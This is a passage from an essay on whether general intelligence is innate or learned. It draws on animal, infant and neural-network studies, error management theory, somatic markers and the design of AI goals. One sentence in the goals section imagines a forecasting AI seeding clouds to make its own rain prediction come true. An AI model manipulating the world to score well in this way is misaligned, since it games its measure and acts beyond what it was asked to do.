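If general intelligence evolved, other animals might have some of it. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) reviews the evidence, most of which concerns a statistical measure called g. Individuals who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on other kinds, and g is the factor that summarises this pattern. *A Modular Mind?*, a study of seven primate species, puts g's share of the variation in performance at about 40 per cent in humans and 23 to 44 per cent in studies of mice.

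Burkart and colleagues think the findings are consistent with general intelligence in rodents and primates, but they want further tests of whether g measures it. They also suggest that some specialised skills develop automatically with fixed content, while others are learned and become automatic with practice. An adult reads a familiar word as effortlessly as she sees its colour, but she had to learn to read. The speed and specialisation of an adult's skill are therefore weak evidence that it is innate.

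Several commentators rejected the inference from g to a general mechanism. Arden and Zietsch (2017) stated the objection in their title, *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*. Expensive cars tend to have better brakes and better heaters than cheap ones, but no single part does both jobs. Similarly, good health or nutrition might improve many separate mental programs at once. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, call general intelligence a statistical abstraction, not a cognitive trait. The reverse inference, from a general mechanism to g, also fails. If every mouse had an equally good general mechanism, it would cause no differences between mice and so would not contribute to g.

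Comparisons between species have a similar weakness, but they raise a problem for a strict version of the Iron Law. According to *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission*, a species that ranks high on one cognitive measure can rank high on others, which suggests few trade-offs between the abilities measured. Tooby could reply that the clever species have more programs. That would explain the pattern, but it would also mean that an animal can become intelligent about one thing without becoming noticeably stupid about others.

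### Two replies from writers on AI

Yudkowsky accepts much of Tooby and Cosmides's case, including that the brain has specialised parts and that some of them deal with particular subjects. But he notes that, compared with chimpanzees, humans can learn a far wider range of tasks that their ancestors never faced. He thinks subject-specific programs can't explain this, because combinatorial explosion produces too many possible tasks for evolution to have prepared a program for each.

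Yudkowsky thinks the important divisions are between components that contribute to many kinds of tasks, such as memory and category formation. He compares them to the heart, which is specialised for pumping blood and not for chasing prey. He has described his paper *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* as an incomplete reply to Tooby and Cosmides.

Tooby and Cosmides could answer that programs can work together. Even the seventeen on their list could combine in 131,071 ways. But finding the useful combinations, including those for tasks no ancestor attempted, would require a general ability. They think that general mechanisms are weak alone but become useful once specialised programs have divided a situation into manageable parts. They disagree with Yudkowsky mainly about which kind of mechanism explains more of what humans can do.

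Jacob Cannell, who writes on AI and neuroscience, rejects much more of their view. In *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015), he proposes that people learn all their significant mental programs. He thinks the brain starts with innate machinery for learning and reward, a rough layout, and a small library of simple circuits, so it is not a blank slate. Adults have specialised brain areas in much the same places as each other, but he thinks these areas acquire their programs through experience.

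One of Cannell's arguments is that the genome can hold only limited information. Its roughly three billion letters can store about six billion bits. He puts the number of connections in the brain at roughly 100 trillion, so even at one bit each, the genome could specify fewer than one in 16,000 of them. It must instead contain instructions for building large areas by repeating simple patterns.

The genome is too small to list the brain's wiring, but it could hold hundreds of specialised programs. Five hundred programs of ten kilobytes each would take up five megabytes, less than one per cent of the genome's capacity. Cannell also grants that useful built-in programs would bring large evolutionary advantages, and that their benefits and drawbacks are hard to measure. His more direct evidence comes from brain experiments. In one, researchers redirected signals from ferrets' eyes to the part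 of the brain that normally handles sound.

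## Experiments on infants, animals and rewired brains

Newborn ferrets have very immature brains, so a surgeon can still change where the nerves from their eyes will grow. The neuroscientist Mriganka Sur and his colleagues did this by destroying some of the optic nerve's usual targets and cutting the input from the ears to the brain's relay station for sound. Nerves from the eyes then grew into that relay station, which passed their signals on to the auditory cortex, the part of the brain's outer layer that normally handles hearing.

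When ferrets' brains were rewired to send input from the eyes to the auditory pathway, cells in auditory cortex began to act like cells in visual cortex. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, found cells there that responded best to lines at a particular angle, with cells of similar preference grouped together. The ferrets also seemed to see rather than hear with this tissue. Von Melchner, Pallas and Sur (2000), in *Visual behaviour mediated by retinal projections directed to the auditory pathway*, rewired only one side of the brain and trained the ferrets, using the normal side, to go to one spout after a light and another after a sound. When a light appeared where only the rewired side could detect it, the ferrets treated it as a light rather than a sound.

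This is strong evidence that auditory cortex does not come with a fixed program for hearing. But it was an imperfect substitute for visual cortex. Its map of angles was less orderly, and the ferrets could not make out stripes as fine as they could with normal vision. Auditory cortex may be better prepared for sound than for sight, or the operation may have left it with a poorer signal.

Many people who have been blind since early childhood use their visual cortex to read Braille. *Functional relevance of cross-modal plasticity in blind humans* (Cohen, Celnik and colleagues, 1997) reports that blind readers made more mistakes when magnetic pulses disrupted this area. The same pulses did not interfere with touch in sighted people. However, *Against cortical reorganisation* (Makin and Krakauer, 2023) argues that in such cases a brain area strengthens abilities it already had rather than acquiring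 a new function. Some specialisation also survives blindness. Ratan Murty and colleagues (2020) found that when people born blind touched 3D-printed faces, the faces activated much the same area that responds to faces in sighted people.

These experiments examine which part of the brain does what. A piece of cortex that can handle either sight or sound might still learn in a heavily biased way. An experimenter can test for such bias by offering an animal two equally good lessons and seeing whether it learns both.

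### Rats, tastes and shocks

In the 1960s many psychologists believed that the same laws of association applied to any signal and any outcome. Garcia and Koelling (1966) tested this in *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*. They gave rats water sweetened with saccharin, and each lick set off a light and a noise. They then made some rats ill with radiation or a lithium injection, and gave others an electric shock to the feet. Later they tested the rats' responses to the taste separately from the light and noise. The rats that had been ill avoided the taste much more than the light and noise, and those that had been shocked did the opposite. A stronger taste or a worse punishment would not explain this reversal.

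Garcia (1981) recalled that several journals rejected the paper. One referee objected that nobody knew how X-rays worked as a punishment, and Garcia suggested that the same was true of shock. His team repeated the experiment using the size and taste of food pellets and got the same pattern.

Domjan (2015), in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, points out a more serious problem: neither experiment had a control group. Illness might make rats wary of any new taste for a while, and shock might make them wary of lights and noises, even if they had learned no association. Domjan and his student Van Miller confirmed that both effects exist but soon wear off.

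They then designed an experiment in which these effects could not matter. Each rat had one training trial, in which a light or a taste came before illness or shock. The next day it got the other punishment without a signal, so every trained rat had experienced both. Four days after that, the rats almost completely avoided a taste that had come before illness or a light that had come before shock. Rats with the other two pairings showed no sign of learning.

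Adult rats might have picked up this bias from a lifetime of meals. Domjan and his colleagues therefore tested five-day-old pups, whose eyes and ears were still closed, using the feel of cardboard in place of light and noise. Pups made ill avoided saccharin but not cardboard, and pups given shocks avoided cardboard but not saccharin. Pups tested at one day old gave similar results. The bias could still come from experience in the womb, but Domjan thinks a genetic explanation is more plausible. He also counts fewer than a dozen studies with the full design, which is few for such a famous result.

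Other species have different biases. Wilcoxon, Dragoin and Kral found in 1971 that quail more readily link sickness with the look of a drink than with its taste. Quail feed by day, whereas rats' ancestors often searched for food in the dark.

These results support Tooby and Cosmides's view that natural selection builds in assumptions about particular subjects. But the assumption could be a small one, that tastes predict trouble in the gut and outside events predict pain in the skin, and ordinary association could explain the rest. It also only makes some links easier to learn than others, since rats can learn to link a taste with a shock under other conditions.

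### What babies expect

The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke proposes that humans start with core knowledge, a set of innate systems for representing objects, agents, number and space. Some designers of AI tests have borrowed her list. The first system represents objects as solid bodies that continue to exist when out of sight, an idea called object permanence. Jean Piaget had concluded that infants lack object permanence until eight or nine months of age, because younger infants do not search for a hidden toy. But an infant might know where the toy is and be unable to plan a search.

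*Object permanence in five-month-old infants* (Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman, 1985) describes a test that required no searching. Infants watched a screen swing back and forth through a half circle, like a drawbridge, until they lost interest. The experimenters then put a box behind it. Sometimes the screen stopped when it reached the box, and sometimes it swung through the full half circle, as if the box had vanished. The infants looked longer at the full swing, although they had already seen that movement repeatedly. In 1992 Karen Wynn also used looking times to test five-month-olds on number. The infants saw one doll go behind a screen to join another, and they looked longer if the screen dropped to reveal one doll than if it revealed two.

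Rivera, Wakeley and Langer (1999) offer a simpler explanation for the drawbridge result in *The drawbridge phenomenon*. They found that infants look longer at the full swing even when nothing is in the way, and argue that infants prefer to watch more movement.

The same doubt applies to looking-time experiments in general. In *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) review the first decade of ManyBabies, a consortium that runs the same infant experiment in many laboratories. They note that a longer look could mean surprise, interest, confusion or preference, and that the usual tasks rarely distinguish these. Infants also shift from preferring familiar things to preferring new ones, for reasons nobody fully understands. Testing more babies does not solve this problem, so some ManyBabies researchers now also measure pupil size and brain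 activity. For object permanence, at least, there is also evidence from simplified reaching tasks, on which young infants succeed.

### Helpers and hinderers

Some psychologists think infants also judge how others behave. In a 2007 experiment by Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom, infants watched a wooden shape with eyes try to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down. When an experimenter offered them both characters, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper. In a later version, with puppets and a box, 75 per cent of nine-month-olds chose the helper.

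Other laboratories had trouble repeating this. In *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020) had detailed advice from Hamlin, but only 16 of 32 infants reached for the helper. In *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015) tried the box version twice, with different experimenters each time, and also failed to replicate the preference.

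ManyBabies then ran the hill experiment in 37 laboratories. Lucca, Yuen and colleagues analysed the choices of 567 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*. About 49 per cent of those who saw the climber chose the helper. In a control version, where the characters pushed an object with no apparent goal, 56 per cent chose the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance.

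McMillan and colleagues say it is hard to tell whether the phenomenon, the method or something else, such as the COVID-19 pandemic, was responsible. Some newer evidence does favor a preference for helpers. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* reports that infants shown a scene with a ball looked more at the helper, and suggests that looking may be a more sensitive measure than reaching. But the hill experiment can no longer support the claim that humans have an innate preference for helpers. Even a reliable preference at eleven months would be weak evidence for that claim, because by then infants have seen people help one another for most of a year.

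Infants' preference for the high-pitched, melodic speech that adults often use with babies did hold up overall in tests at 67 laboratories. The recordings were in North American English, and the preference was stronger in infants who heard that dialect at home, so even this preference depends partly on experience.

### Chicks in an impossible world

Researchers can raise a chick in an empty room to find out what it knows without experience, which they cannot do with a baby. Chicks walk on their first day and become attached to the first object they see, a process called imprinting. A chick will try to rejoin that object when it disappears.

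Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024), in *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, hatched eight chicks in darkness. For four days, each lived with a single object that moved around a virtual room on the surrounding screens and was never hidden. In the tests, the object moved behind one of two virtual barriers and stayed there for two minutes. All eight chicks spent more time near the correct barrier during the first minute. In a harder test, a barrier moved in front of the object and carried it to one side, and seven of the eight went to the right place.

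The second experiment, which Spelke also co-authored, gave some chicks evidence against object permanence. Four chicks lived in a normal world, where an object that went behind one of two barriers always came out from behind the same barrier. Another four lived in a world where it always came out from behind the other barrier, as if it had teleported. Both worlds were equally predictable, and a learner with no expectations about objects should have mastered either. After thousands of these events, all eight chicks searched behind the barrier where the object had disappeared.

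Four chicks per world is a very small sample, even though they all behaved the same way. A chick might also follow a simpler rule, such as going to whatever last hid the object. Either way, the chicks had a preconception that four days of contrary evidence did not shift. Such a preconception does confine a learner, which gives premise 1 of the blank-slate objection some support. But it does a chick no harm in a world where objects do not teleport.

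Experience still matters, since chicks that see an object jump from place to place develop poorer object permanence. Other built-in tendencies may be much weaker. In 2026, researchers led by Queen Mary University of London proposed that newborn chicks and turtles have many slight, short-lived biases about sound, movement and colour, and make good choices by combining them.

### Networks that see what chicks see

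Chicks can also recognise an object from new angles. In an experiment with 35 chicks, each spent its first week with one virtual object, which rocked back and forth through 60 degrees. In the second week, each chick chose between this object, shown from 12 ranges of viewpoint, 11 of them new, and an unfamiliar one. The chicks generally stayed near the familiar object, even when its new view differed more, pixel by pixel, from what they had seen than the unfamiliar object did.

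The chicks' ability to recognize objects after seeing so little does not prove that they have innate knowledge of shape. To test whether such knowledge is needed, the psychologist Justin Wood and his colleagues gave artificial neural networks the same visual experience. In *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024) built a virtual copy of the chamber, moved a simulated viewer around it, and trained networks on the resulting pictures.

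They began with convolutional networks, which are built to detect the same small patterns all over an image. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

| Convolutional network | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 4 layers | 52.5% | 77.2% |
| 10 layers | 60.1% | 88.9% |
| 34 layers | 76.1% | About 80% |

The 34-layer network did quite well before training because its structure already suited images. The smaller ones started out worse and gained more from training. Pandey, Lee and colleagues then tried vision transformers, which lack this built-in spatial structure. The transformers learned by treating images that appeared within about a third of a second of each other as related. They matched or exceeded the chicks' performance, though they did slightly worse than the convolutional networks. Most also did well and badly on the same viewpoints as the chicks.

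A newborn chick takes in a lot of visual data, even compared with modern learning programs, which have a reputation for being "data hungry" (Garimella, Pak and colleagues, 2024, *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation*). If its brain takes in ten images a second and it sleeps half the time, it gets about three million images in its first week, whereas the networks had at most 80,000. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025) found in *Computational origins of shape perception* that seeing many views of the same object causes transformers to sort objects by shape instead of colour. An animal gets these views just by moving around.

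The comparison was not perfectly fair to the chicks. In the main test, the researchers trained a simple classifier on top of each network using labelled pictures of both objects, whereas chicks get no labels. The convolutional networks and three of the four sizes of transformer also succeeded in a second test without labels. The researchers also moved the viewer, whereas a chick moves itself and wants to stay near its object.

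Their newest experiment simulated the waves of spontaneous activity that sweep across the retina before birth or hatching, when an animal has yet to see anything. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026), in *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, used settings for chicks and trained transformers on up to 160,000 images of the simulated waves. Early layers became sensitive to edges and later layers to shapes, and each successive layer drew on a wider area of the image. Newborn visual systems share all three features, which the untrained networks lacked. The features did not develop when the researchers shuffled the images so that the waves no longer moved smoothly.

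Their conclusion that there is no need to give genes a central role in organising the visual system goes too far, because the experiment shows that learning could produce this structure, not that it does so in animals. The retina that makes the waves is also inherited. Genes may not need to specify an edge detector if they can build a retina that produces suitable training images. Wood, Ullman and colleagues suggest that chicks may acquire object permanence in a similar way, since retinal waves, like objects, hold together and move along continuous paths. Learning may then slow before the chick encounters any teleporting objects.

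These comparisons favour the empiricists on object recognition, because a learner with no built-in knowledge of objects can do what chicks do. But they don't support a blank slate, because the transformers are built to treat images seen in quick succession as belonging together, and they failed when this was false. The networks also didn't have to find hidden objects, the task on which the chicks ignored the evidence. In a 2026 lecture, *Using digital twins to probe the origins of intelligence*, Samantha Wood, who works on the same experiments, described the successful combination as domain-general networks with "structured, domain-optimized bodies".

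### What can fit in a genome

A training signal that takes up little of the genome would be useful, because the genome has little room. Cannell estimated that it could specify fewer than one in 16,000 of the brain's connections, but he allowed only one bit for each, which is not enough to specify where a connection goes. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes about 36 bits, so a full list of connections would be some 600,000 times the size of the genome.

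The neuroscientist Anthony Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains* (2019). It does not apply to the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections. Identifying the two neurons in each connection takes 18 bits, so the full list takes 126,000 bits, less than a thousandth of what the worm's genome can hold. The human genome, by contrast, has to rely on rules such as "connect each cell of this type to its nearest neighbours", which takes the same space however many cells there are.

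Zador thinks animals have considerable innate ability despite the bottleneck, because many function too well too soon after birth to have learned most of what they do. He argues that the rules must therefore produce useful circuits without much experience. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, including Zador, tested whether this is possible. They used a small network as an artificial genome. It calculated the strength of the connection between two neurons in a larger network from the neurons' labels. They adjusted the small network until the large one it built could do a task from the start.

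The artificial genome could be several orders of magnitude smaller than the list of connections, and the large network could still perform nearly as well before any training as a fully trained one. This shows only that such rules exist for some artificial networks, which are far simpler than brains, but it gives some experimental support to the idea that a small genome can encode innate skills. On the harder problems, though not the simple ones, passing through the bottleneck also made the networks better at learning new tasks. The compact rules could not preserve every detail of a circuit, and what they preserved was useful beyond the original task.

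## Whether thinking needs cognitive biases, emotions and goals

A chick's expectation that hidden objects still exist is useful because it is true. But natural selection favours whatever leads to more descendants, including some mistakes. So perhaps human errors and feelings are part of what makes people intelligent, and a machine without them could not think well. This is much stronger than the claim that every learner needs an inductive bias. Cognitive biases, emotions and goals are best considered separately, because a mind might need one of them but not the others.

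### Mistakes that pay

In 2000 the psychologists Martie Haselton and David Buss proposed error management theory, which starts from the fact that some mistakes are more harmful than others. Suppose an animal hears a rustle in the grass. If it runs away, it loses 1 unit, whether or not there is a snake. If it stays, it loses 100 units if there is a snake and nothing if there isn't. If the chance of a snake is p, an animal that stays loses 100p units on average, so running is better whenever p is above 1 per cent.

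Now suppose that snakes cause 2 per cent of rustles, and that the animal hears 1,000 of them.

| Policy | Mistakes | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Always run | 980 | 1,000 |
| Never run | 20 | 2,000 |

The animal that always runs is wrong 49 times as often but pays half as much.

In *The Paranoid Optimist*, Haselton and Nettle (2006) consider an animal that sees something that might be a snake or a stick. They assume that there are nine sticks for every snake and that missing a snake does 50 times as much harm as a false alarm. The animal should then treat the object as a snake even if a stick is more than five times as likely as a snake to look like that, which leaves only about a 2 per cent chance that the object is a snake.

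They use the same reasoning to explain many known biases. For example, people judge a sound that is getting louder to be closer, and moving faster, than a matched sound that is fading, so they prepare too early for whatever is coming. This usually does less harm than preparing too late. The theory also predicts which way a bias will go. Haselton and Buss argue that men overestimate women's sexual interest because a missed opportunity was worse for male ancestors than a rejection, and that women doubt men's commitment because desertion was worse for female ancestors than a missed partner. In a later chapter in *Biases in Social Judgment*, Haselton and Buss (2003) propose that some biases "should not be viewed as flaws at all".

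### Biased action and biased belief

The snake calculation shows when an animal should run, but not what it should believe. The animal that always runs may correctly believe that the chance of a snake is 2 per cent. McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, make this objection using the example of George Clooney in a bar. Suppose he thinks it worth approaching a woman if the chance that she will welcome it is more than 1 per cent, and he knows that 2 per cent of women would. He will approach every woman and be rejected 98 per cent of the time, even though his beliefs are all true. Likewise, the best way to deal with an approaching sound is to estimate accurately when it will arrive and then get ready early.

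They trace the confusion to Haselton and Nettle's definition of adopting a belief, which includes merely behaving as if it were true. Under that definition, any cautious action counts as a biased belief.

False beliefs could still be useful if something prevented accurate ones. Perhaps the brain tissue needed to calculate correct probabilities would use too much energy. An animal limited to rough estimates is then better off if they err on the safe side. Or the mind may be largely general-purpose, so that improving its judgement in one area makes it worse in another. But as McKay and Efferson point out, this does not fit well with the massive modularity that many evolutionary psychologists favour, since natural selection could presumably improve each module without disturbing the rest.

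It is also hard to show that people have false beliefs of this kind, because the same behaviour can have several causes. Someone who is too cautious may overestimate the chance of danger or how bad it would be. In one experiment, Andreas Wilke and Clark Barrett paid people for each correct guess about whether the next place they searched on a computer would contain an item such as fruit. The participants acted as though fruit came in streaks, although it was distributed like heads in a series of coin tosses. But no way of guessing coin tosses is better than any other, so someone who knew the truth could have guessed the same way and expected to earn just as much.

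McKay and the philosopher Daniel Dennett looked for false beliefs that evolution favoured for their own sake, rather than as by-products or cautious ways of acting. Of the candidates they considered, only positive illusions, such as people's tendency to overestimate their chances of success, met their criteria.

Error management theory therefore gives a machine little reason to adopt our biases. If it can estimate probabilities well and knows how much harm each mistake would do, it can take every sensible precaution without believing anything false. Those harms would also differ from ours, since a snakebite would do little damage to a steel robot.

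### Simple rules that predict better

A different defence of biased minds is that ignoring information can make predictions more accurate. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, base this claim on a standard formula from statistics:

total error = bias² + variance + noise

In another technical sense, "bias" is the gap between the truth and a learner's average guess across all the data samples it might have seen. Variance measures how much the guess changes from sample to sample, and noise is the part of the error that no learner can avoid.

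Suppose the true average temperature on 1 May is 10 degrees. One forecaster guesses 12 whatever sample of past records she gets, so her bias is 2, her variance is 0, and her expected squared error is 4 before noise. Another forecaster guesses 5 for half the samples and 15 for the other half. His average guess is 10, so his bias is 0, but his variance is 25, which makes his expected squared error much larger than hers.

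Gigerenzer and Brighton fitted polynomial curves to samples of 30 daily temperatures from London in 2000. A polynomial's degree is the highest power of x in its formula, and a higher degree allows more bends. Curves with more bends matched the 30 days more closely, but curves of degree 4 were the best at predicting other days, because the extra bends in more complicated curves mostly followed chance variation in the sample.

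They then invented a town whose true temperature curve had degree 3. A degree-2 curve made better predictions than a degree-10 curve, even though only the degree-10 curve could match the true curve exactly.

They think that human rules of thumb work for a similar reason. One of these rules, called take-the-best, can be used to guess which of two cities is larger:

1. Go through the clues, such as whether a city has a top football team, starting with the most reliable.
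2. Stop at the first clue that favours one of the cities.
3. Choose that city and ignore all the other clues.

In 20 studies of choices like this, take-the-best used an average of 2.4 clues, while multiple regression, a standard method that gives every clue a weight, used 7.7. Regression fit the cases used to build it more closely, but take-the-best was more accurate on new ones. When Gigerenzer and Brighton's group asked expert audiences to predict the result, experienced decision theorists expected take-the-best to do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression.

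Take-the-best ranks each clue without considering how it overlaps with the others. A more elaborate version that accounted for this overlap did better than take-the-best in one artificial environment and worse in another. In both cases, nearly all the difference came from variance. Simple rules help mainly because their predictions change little from one small sample to another.

Gigerenzer and Brighton conclude that a mind is better off with a toolbox of specialised rules than with one general-purpose tool that has many adjustable parts. Their results are good evidence that a learner with little data needs a strong inductive bias. The results are weaker evidence against general methods, because a general learner could prefer simple curves when it has 30 observations and allow more bends when it has 3,000. They also give a learner no reason to copy human mistakes.

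Conjecture's *Biases are engines of cognition* (2022), a short essay from an AI company, goes much further. It claims that each cognitive bias exploits a regularity in the world, and that evolution produced human general intelligence by combining enough of these biases. The essay offers no experiments, and it treats a useful shortcut and the errors it causes as the same thing. For example, people often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of cases. This works quite well, but it misleads them when the news covers plane crashes far more than car crashes. A mind could keep the shortcut and correct for the uneven coverage. Even if evolution did build human intelligence out of such shortcuts, there may be other ways to build a general mind.

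### Damasio's patients

The case that thinking needs emotions begins with patients studied by the neurologist Antonio Damasio and his colleagues. These patients had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the middle of the frontal lobes. Their intelligence was largely intact, but their emotional reactions were weak, and they made decisions that harmed their finances and friendships.

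Damasio proposed the somatic marker hypothesis to explain this. When people consider an option, the brain produces an emotional signal learned from earlier outcomes. A negative signal acts as an alarm and a positive one as an incentive. The patients can still reason about their options but lack these signals.

His group tested the idea with the Iowa gambling task. Players start with a loan of $2,000 in play money and turn over cards from four decks. Every card pays something, but some also carry a penalty, and the players can't predict which.

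| | Decks A and B | Decks C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Winnings over ten cards | $1,000 | $500 |
| Penalties over ten cards | $1,250 | $250 |
| Result | $250 loss | $250 gain |

The game ends after 100 cards, though the players don't know this. Someone who chose only from A and B would lose $2,500, which is more than the loan.

Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1997), in *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy*, periodically stopped the game to ask players what they knew. They also measured the electrical conductance of the skin, which rises when people sweat. On average, healthy players had a hunch about the decks by about the 50th card and could explain which were good by about the 80th. Before they had even a hunch, they began to sweat slightly when considering a bad deck and to prefer the good ones. The patients showed no such response and kept choosing badly, including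 several who had worked out which decks were bad.

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the healthy players had known more than the original questions revealed. They repeated the experiment with healthy people and got the original results when they asked the original questions, but more detailed questions showed that most players knew a good deal much earlier. According to Stocco and Fum (2007), players who knew more also tended to perform better. So healthy players may have chosen the good decks because they knew those decks were better, without help from unconscious signals.

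This does not explain why the patients who knew which decks were bad still chose them. Maia and McClelland, who did not test any patients or measure sweating, suggested that the patients might have trouble reversing a habit that had once been rewarded. Decks A and B pay twice as much per card as the others, so they look better until the penalties arrive.

Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, replied that stopping a habit also requires an emotional signal. They noted that the patients leave a bad deck after a loss, but go back to it sooner and more often than healthy players. In their view, the hypothesis never depended on players being ignorant of the decks.

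That reply is fair, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, because an emotional signal can then explain a failure to reverse a habit as easily as a failure to decide. Damage to another part of the frontal lobes, important for working memory, also makes people worse at the game, so a poor score alone does not show an emotional problem. The patients who knew better are still good evidence that knowledge alone does not guarantee sensible action.

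### A signal or a feeling

Even if Damasio's group is right, it doesn't follow that thinking requires feelings. Bechara and colleagues say that somatic markers can be unconscious. The hypothesis requires something that marks options as good or bad and affects the choice between them.

A very simple program could learn to choose the better decks in the gambling task. It would record the average result from each deck, usually choose the deck with the highest average, and occasionally try the others. With enough cards, its averages would approach a loss of $25 a card for the bad decks and a gain of $25 for the good ones. The program would do better than the patients, though hardly anyone would say it has feelings. Emotions can also make decisions worse. Bechara and colleagues note that in certain tasks, patients without normal emotional reactions make better decisions than healthy people.

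But emotions do more than rate options. Cosmides and Tooby describe them as programs that coordinate the mind's other programs. Suppose someone walking alone at night hears footsteps behind her. Fear makes her listen more closely, forget her hunger and notice possible hiding places, and it prepares her body to run. Some programs conflict, such as those for falling asleep and those for escaping an attacker. Something has to determine which ones run, and this does not always go smoothly, as Tooby found on his Sierra cliff.

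This is a plausible account of why a mind with many parts and limited time would need something like emotions. But a phone does a crude version of the same job when its battery runs low, by dimming the screen, stopping background app updates and slowing its processor. A general mind would need far more elaborate signals of value and priority, but no one has shown that those signals must feel like anything.

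Functionalist philosophers think that any state that plays the whole role of fear is fear. If they are right, a machine with sufficiently elaborate signals might have feelings. Even so, its designers would only need to build the signals. Its emotions would not have to resemble ours, which evolved to deal with problems such as infection and unfaithful mates.

### Why knowledge does not select an action

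Hume argued that reason alone cannot move anyone to act, much as Yudkowsky argued that beliefs about goals do not give a mind goals.

Pinker argues against the idea of general intelligence. He defines intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. Whether a basketball move is intelligent can therefore depend on whether the player is trying to win or lose, and on whether the game follows professional or college rules. Since no collection of facts includes a goal, something outside the system has to provide one. Natural selection gave people several, including comfort, status, curiosity and the welfare of those they love. Pinker concludes that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and that engineers will keep producing better gadgets but no all-purpose intelligence.

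He is right that a goal has to come from somewhere, but his conclusion doesn't follow. A player bribed to lose without being caught needs to know almost everything a player trying to win knows. A taxi driver doesn't need a separate intelligence for each address. If the same knowledge and planning ability can serve many goals, the mind that has them is general in the ordinary sense. Differences between environments are a more serious limit, because a method that works in one may fail in another. But professional and college basketball have most things in common, and so do most of the environments people face.

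### A large learner and a small steering system

If one ability can serve many goals, a mind might keep its goals in one part and its learning in another. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks the human brain is roughly like this. In *Response to Blake Richards*, he estimates that well over 90 per cent of the brain's volume, including the whole cortex, learns within a person's lifetime. The genome more or less fixes the rest, mainly the brainstem and hypothalamus, which provide innate drives that steer what the learning part learns.

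Byrnes compares these drives to the scoring rules that engineers use to train machines. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play chess, learned from a reward for winning. With a different reward, the same program could learn suicide chess, in which players try to lose their pieces. Byrnes therefore expects that a machine with a learning system like the human cortex and different drives could be as capable as a person but lack our friendliness, laziness or tribal loyalty.

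The percentages are his own estimates, and volume is a poor guide to how much is innate, since a small circuit can create a strong tendency. The rewired ferrets are consistent with his proposal, because their auditory cortex learned to process sight. The rats that readily linked tastes with illness but not with shock are harder to explain, because their learning seems to favour certain pairings, so the two parts may be less separate than he suggests. But his proposal shows how a mind could have innate goals and still learn most of what it knows.

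It also leaves a large gap between simple drives and adult aims. A mother may want her children to have rich, fulfilling lives, but she has to learn what such a life is. Byrnes doubts that innate circuits can refer directly to an idea she hasn't learned yet. He says nobody knows how human drives give rise to friendship or envy, or which drives would make a machine want people to flourish. One commenter objected that a machine's architecture matters more than its reward function. Byrnes agreed that nobody can predict what a machine will do from its reward function alone.

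### Whether a predictor has goals

In 2015 Tooby distinguished animals, which he called "motivated intelligences capable of taking action", from the AI systems of the time. Natural selection favoured mental programs that controlled animals' behaviour well, whereas the machines had only trivial motivations and a narrow range of actions. He compared the machines to Buddhas, brilliant teachers who contemplate without desire, and thought it would be insane to give them desires. Engineers have since built systems that carry out long tasks on their own, so his description no longer fits all AI. But it raises the possibility that a mind could understand a great deal without wanting anything.

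Solomonoff's ideal learner is a mind without goals. It only predicts, and it becomes an agent only when AIXI adds a reward signal. A predictor doesn't need even the goal of being right. Engineers judge a weather model by its accuracy, and they can adjust it until its forecasts are accurate without making it try to be accurate. If it did try, and could act, it might seed clouds to make its forecast of rain come true. An ordinary weather model doesn't do this, because it doesn't choose its forecasts for their effects.

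Byrnes says that learning to predict is not enough to teach a system which actions to take. But a predictor can describe other people's reasons and plans. One commenter on his essay reported asking the language model GPT how to find out what a protein from a horse virus does. GPT suggested real analysis programs, although it could not run them. If a person or another program carried out such suggestions, the combination could pursue a goal set by whoever asked the question.

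A general mind that only answers questions needs no goals of its own, but it does need direction. No real machine can predict everything, so it needs a question or a goal to make some facts more relevant than others. Without one, it faces the frame problem.

A general mind needs more to act than to think. One that ran a city's water supply would need a goal, such as keeping clean water flowing, and a way of putting a burst main ahead of a routine inspection. It would probably also need shortcuts, because it could not calculate everything in time, and these would sometimes lead to errors. Those errors would depend on its own shortcuts and on how its pipes behave. It would not need our fear of snakes, and there is no good evidence that it would have to feel anything when a pipe burst.

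## Machine-learning experiments on what to build in

Engineers can leave an ingredient out of a learning machine and see whether it still learns, which psychologists can rarely do with animals. Such experiments bear on a long dispute between Marcus and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (the study of machines that learn from rewards). Marcus thinks designers should build in a good deal about how the world is organised, while Sutton thinks they should build in ways of learning and let the machine find out the rest.

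### Ten ingredients and a bitter lesson

For his 2017 debate with LeCun, Marcus drew up a list of ten things that an intelligent machine might need to have innately:

- representations of objects
- structured representations like those of algebra, in which parts combine according to rules
- operations over variables, such as a rule for doubling that works on any number
- a distinction between types and tokens, such as cups in general and this cup
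- a capacity to represent sets, places, paths, trajectories, obstacles and lasting individuals
- a way to represent what an object can be used for
- contiguity in space and time
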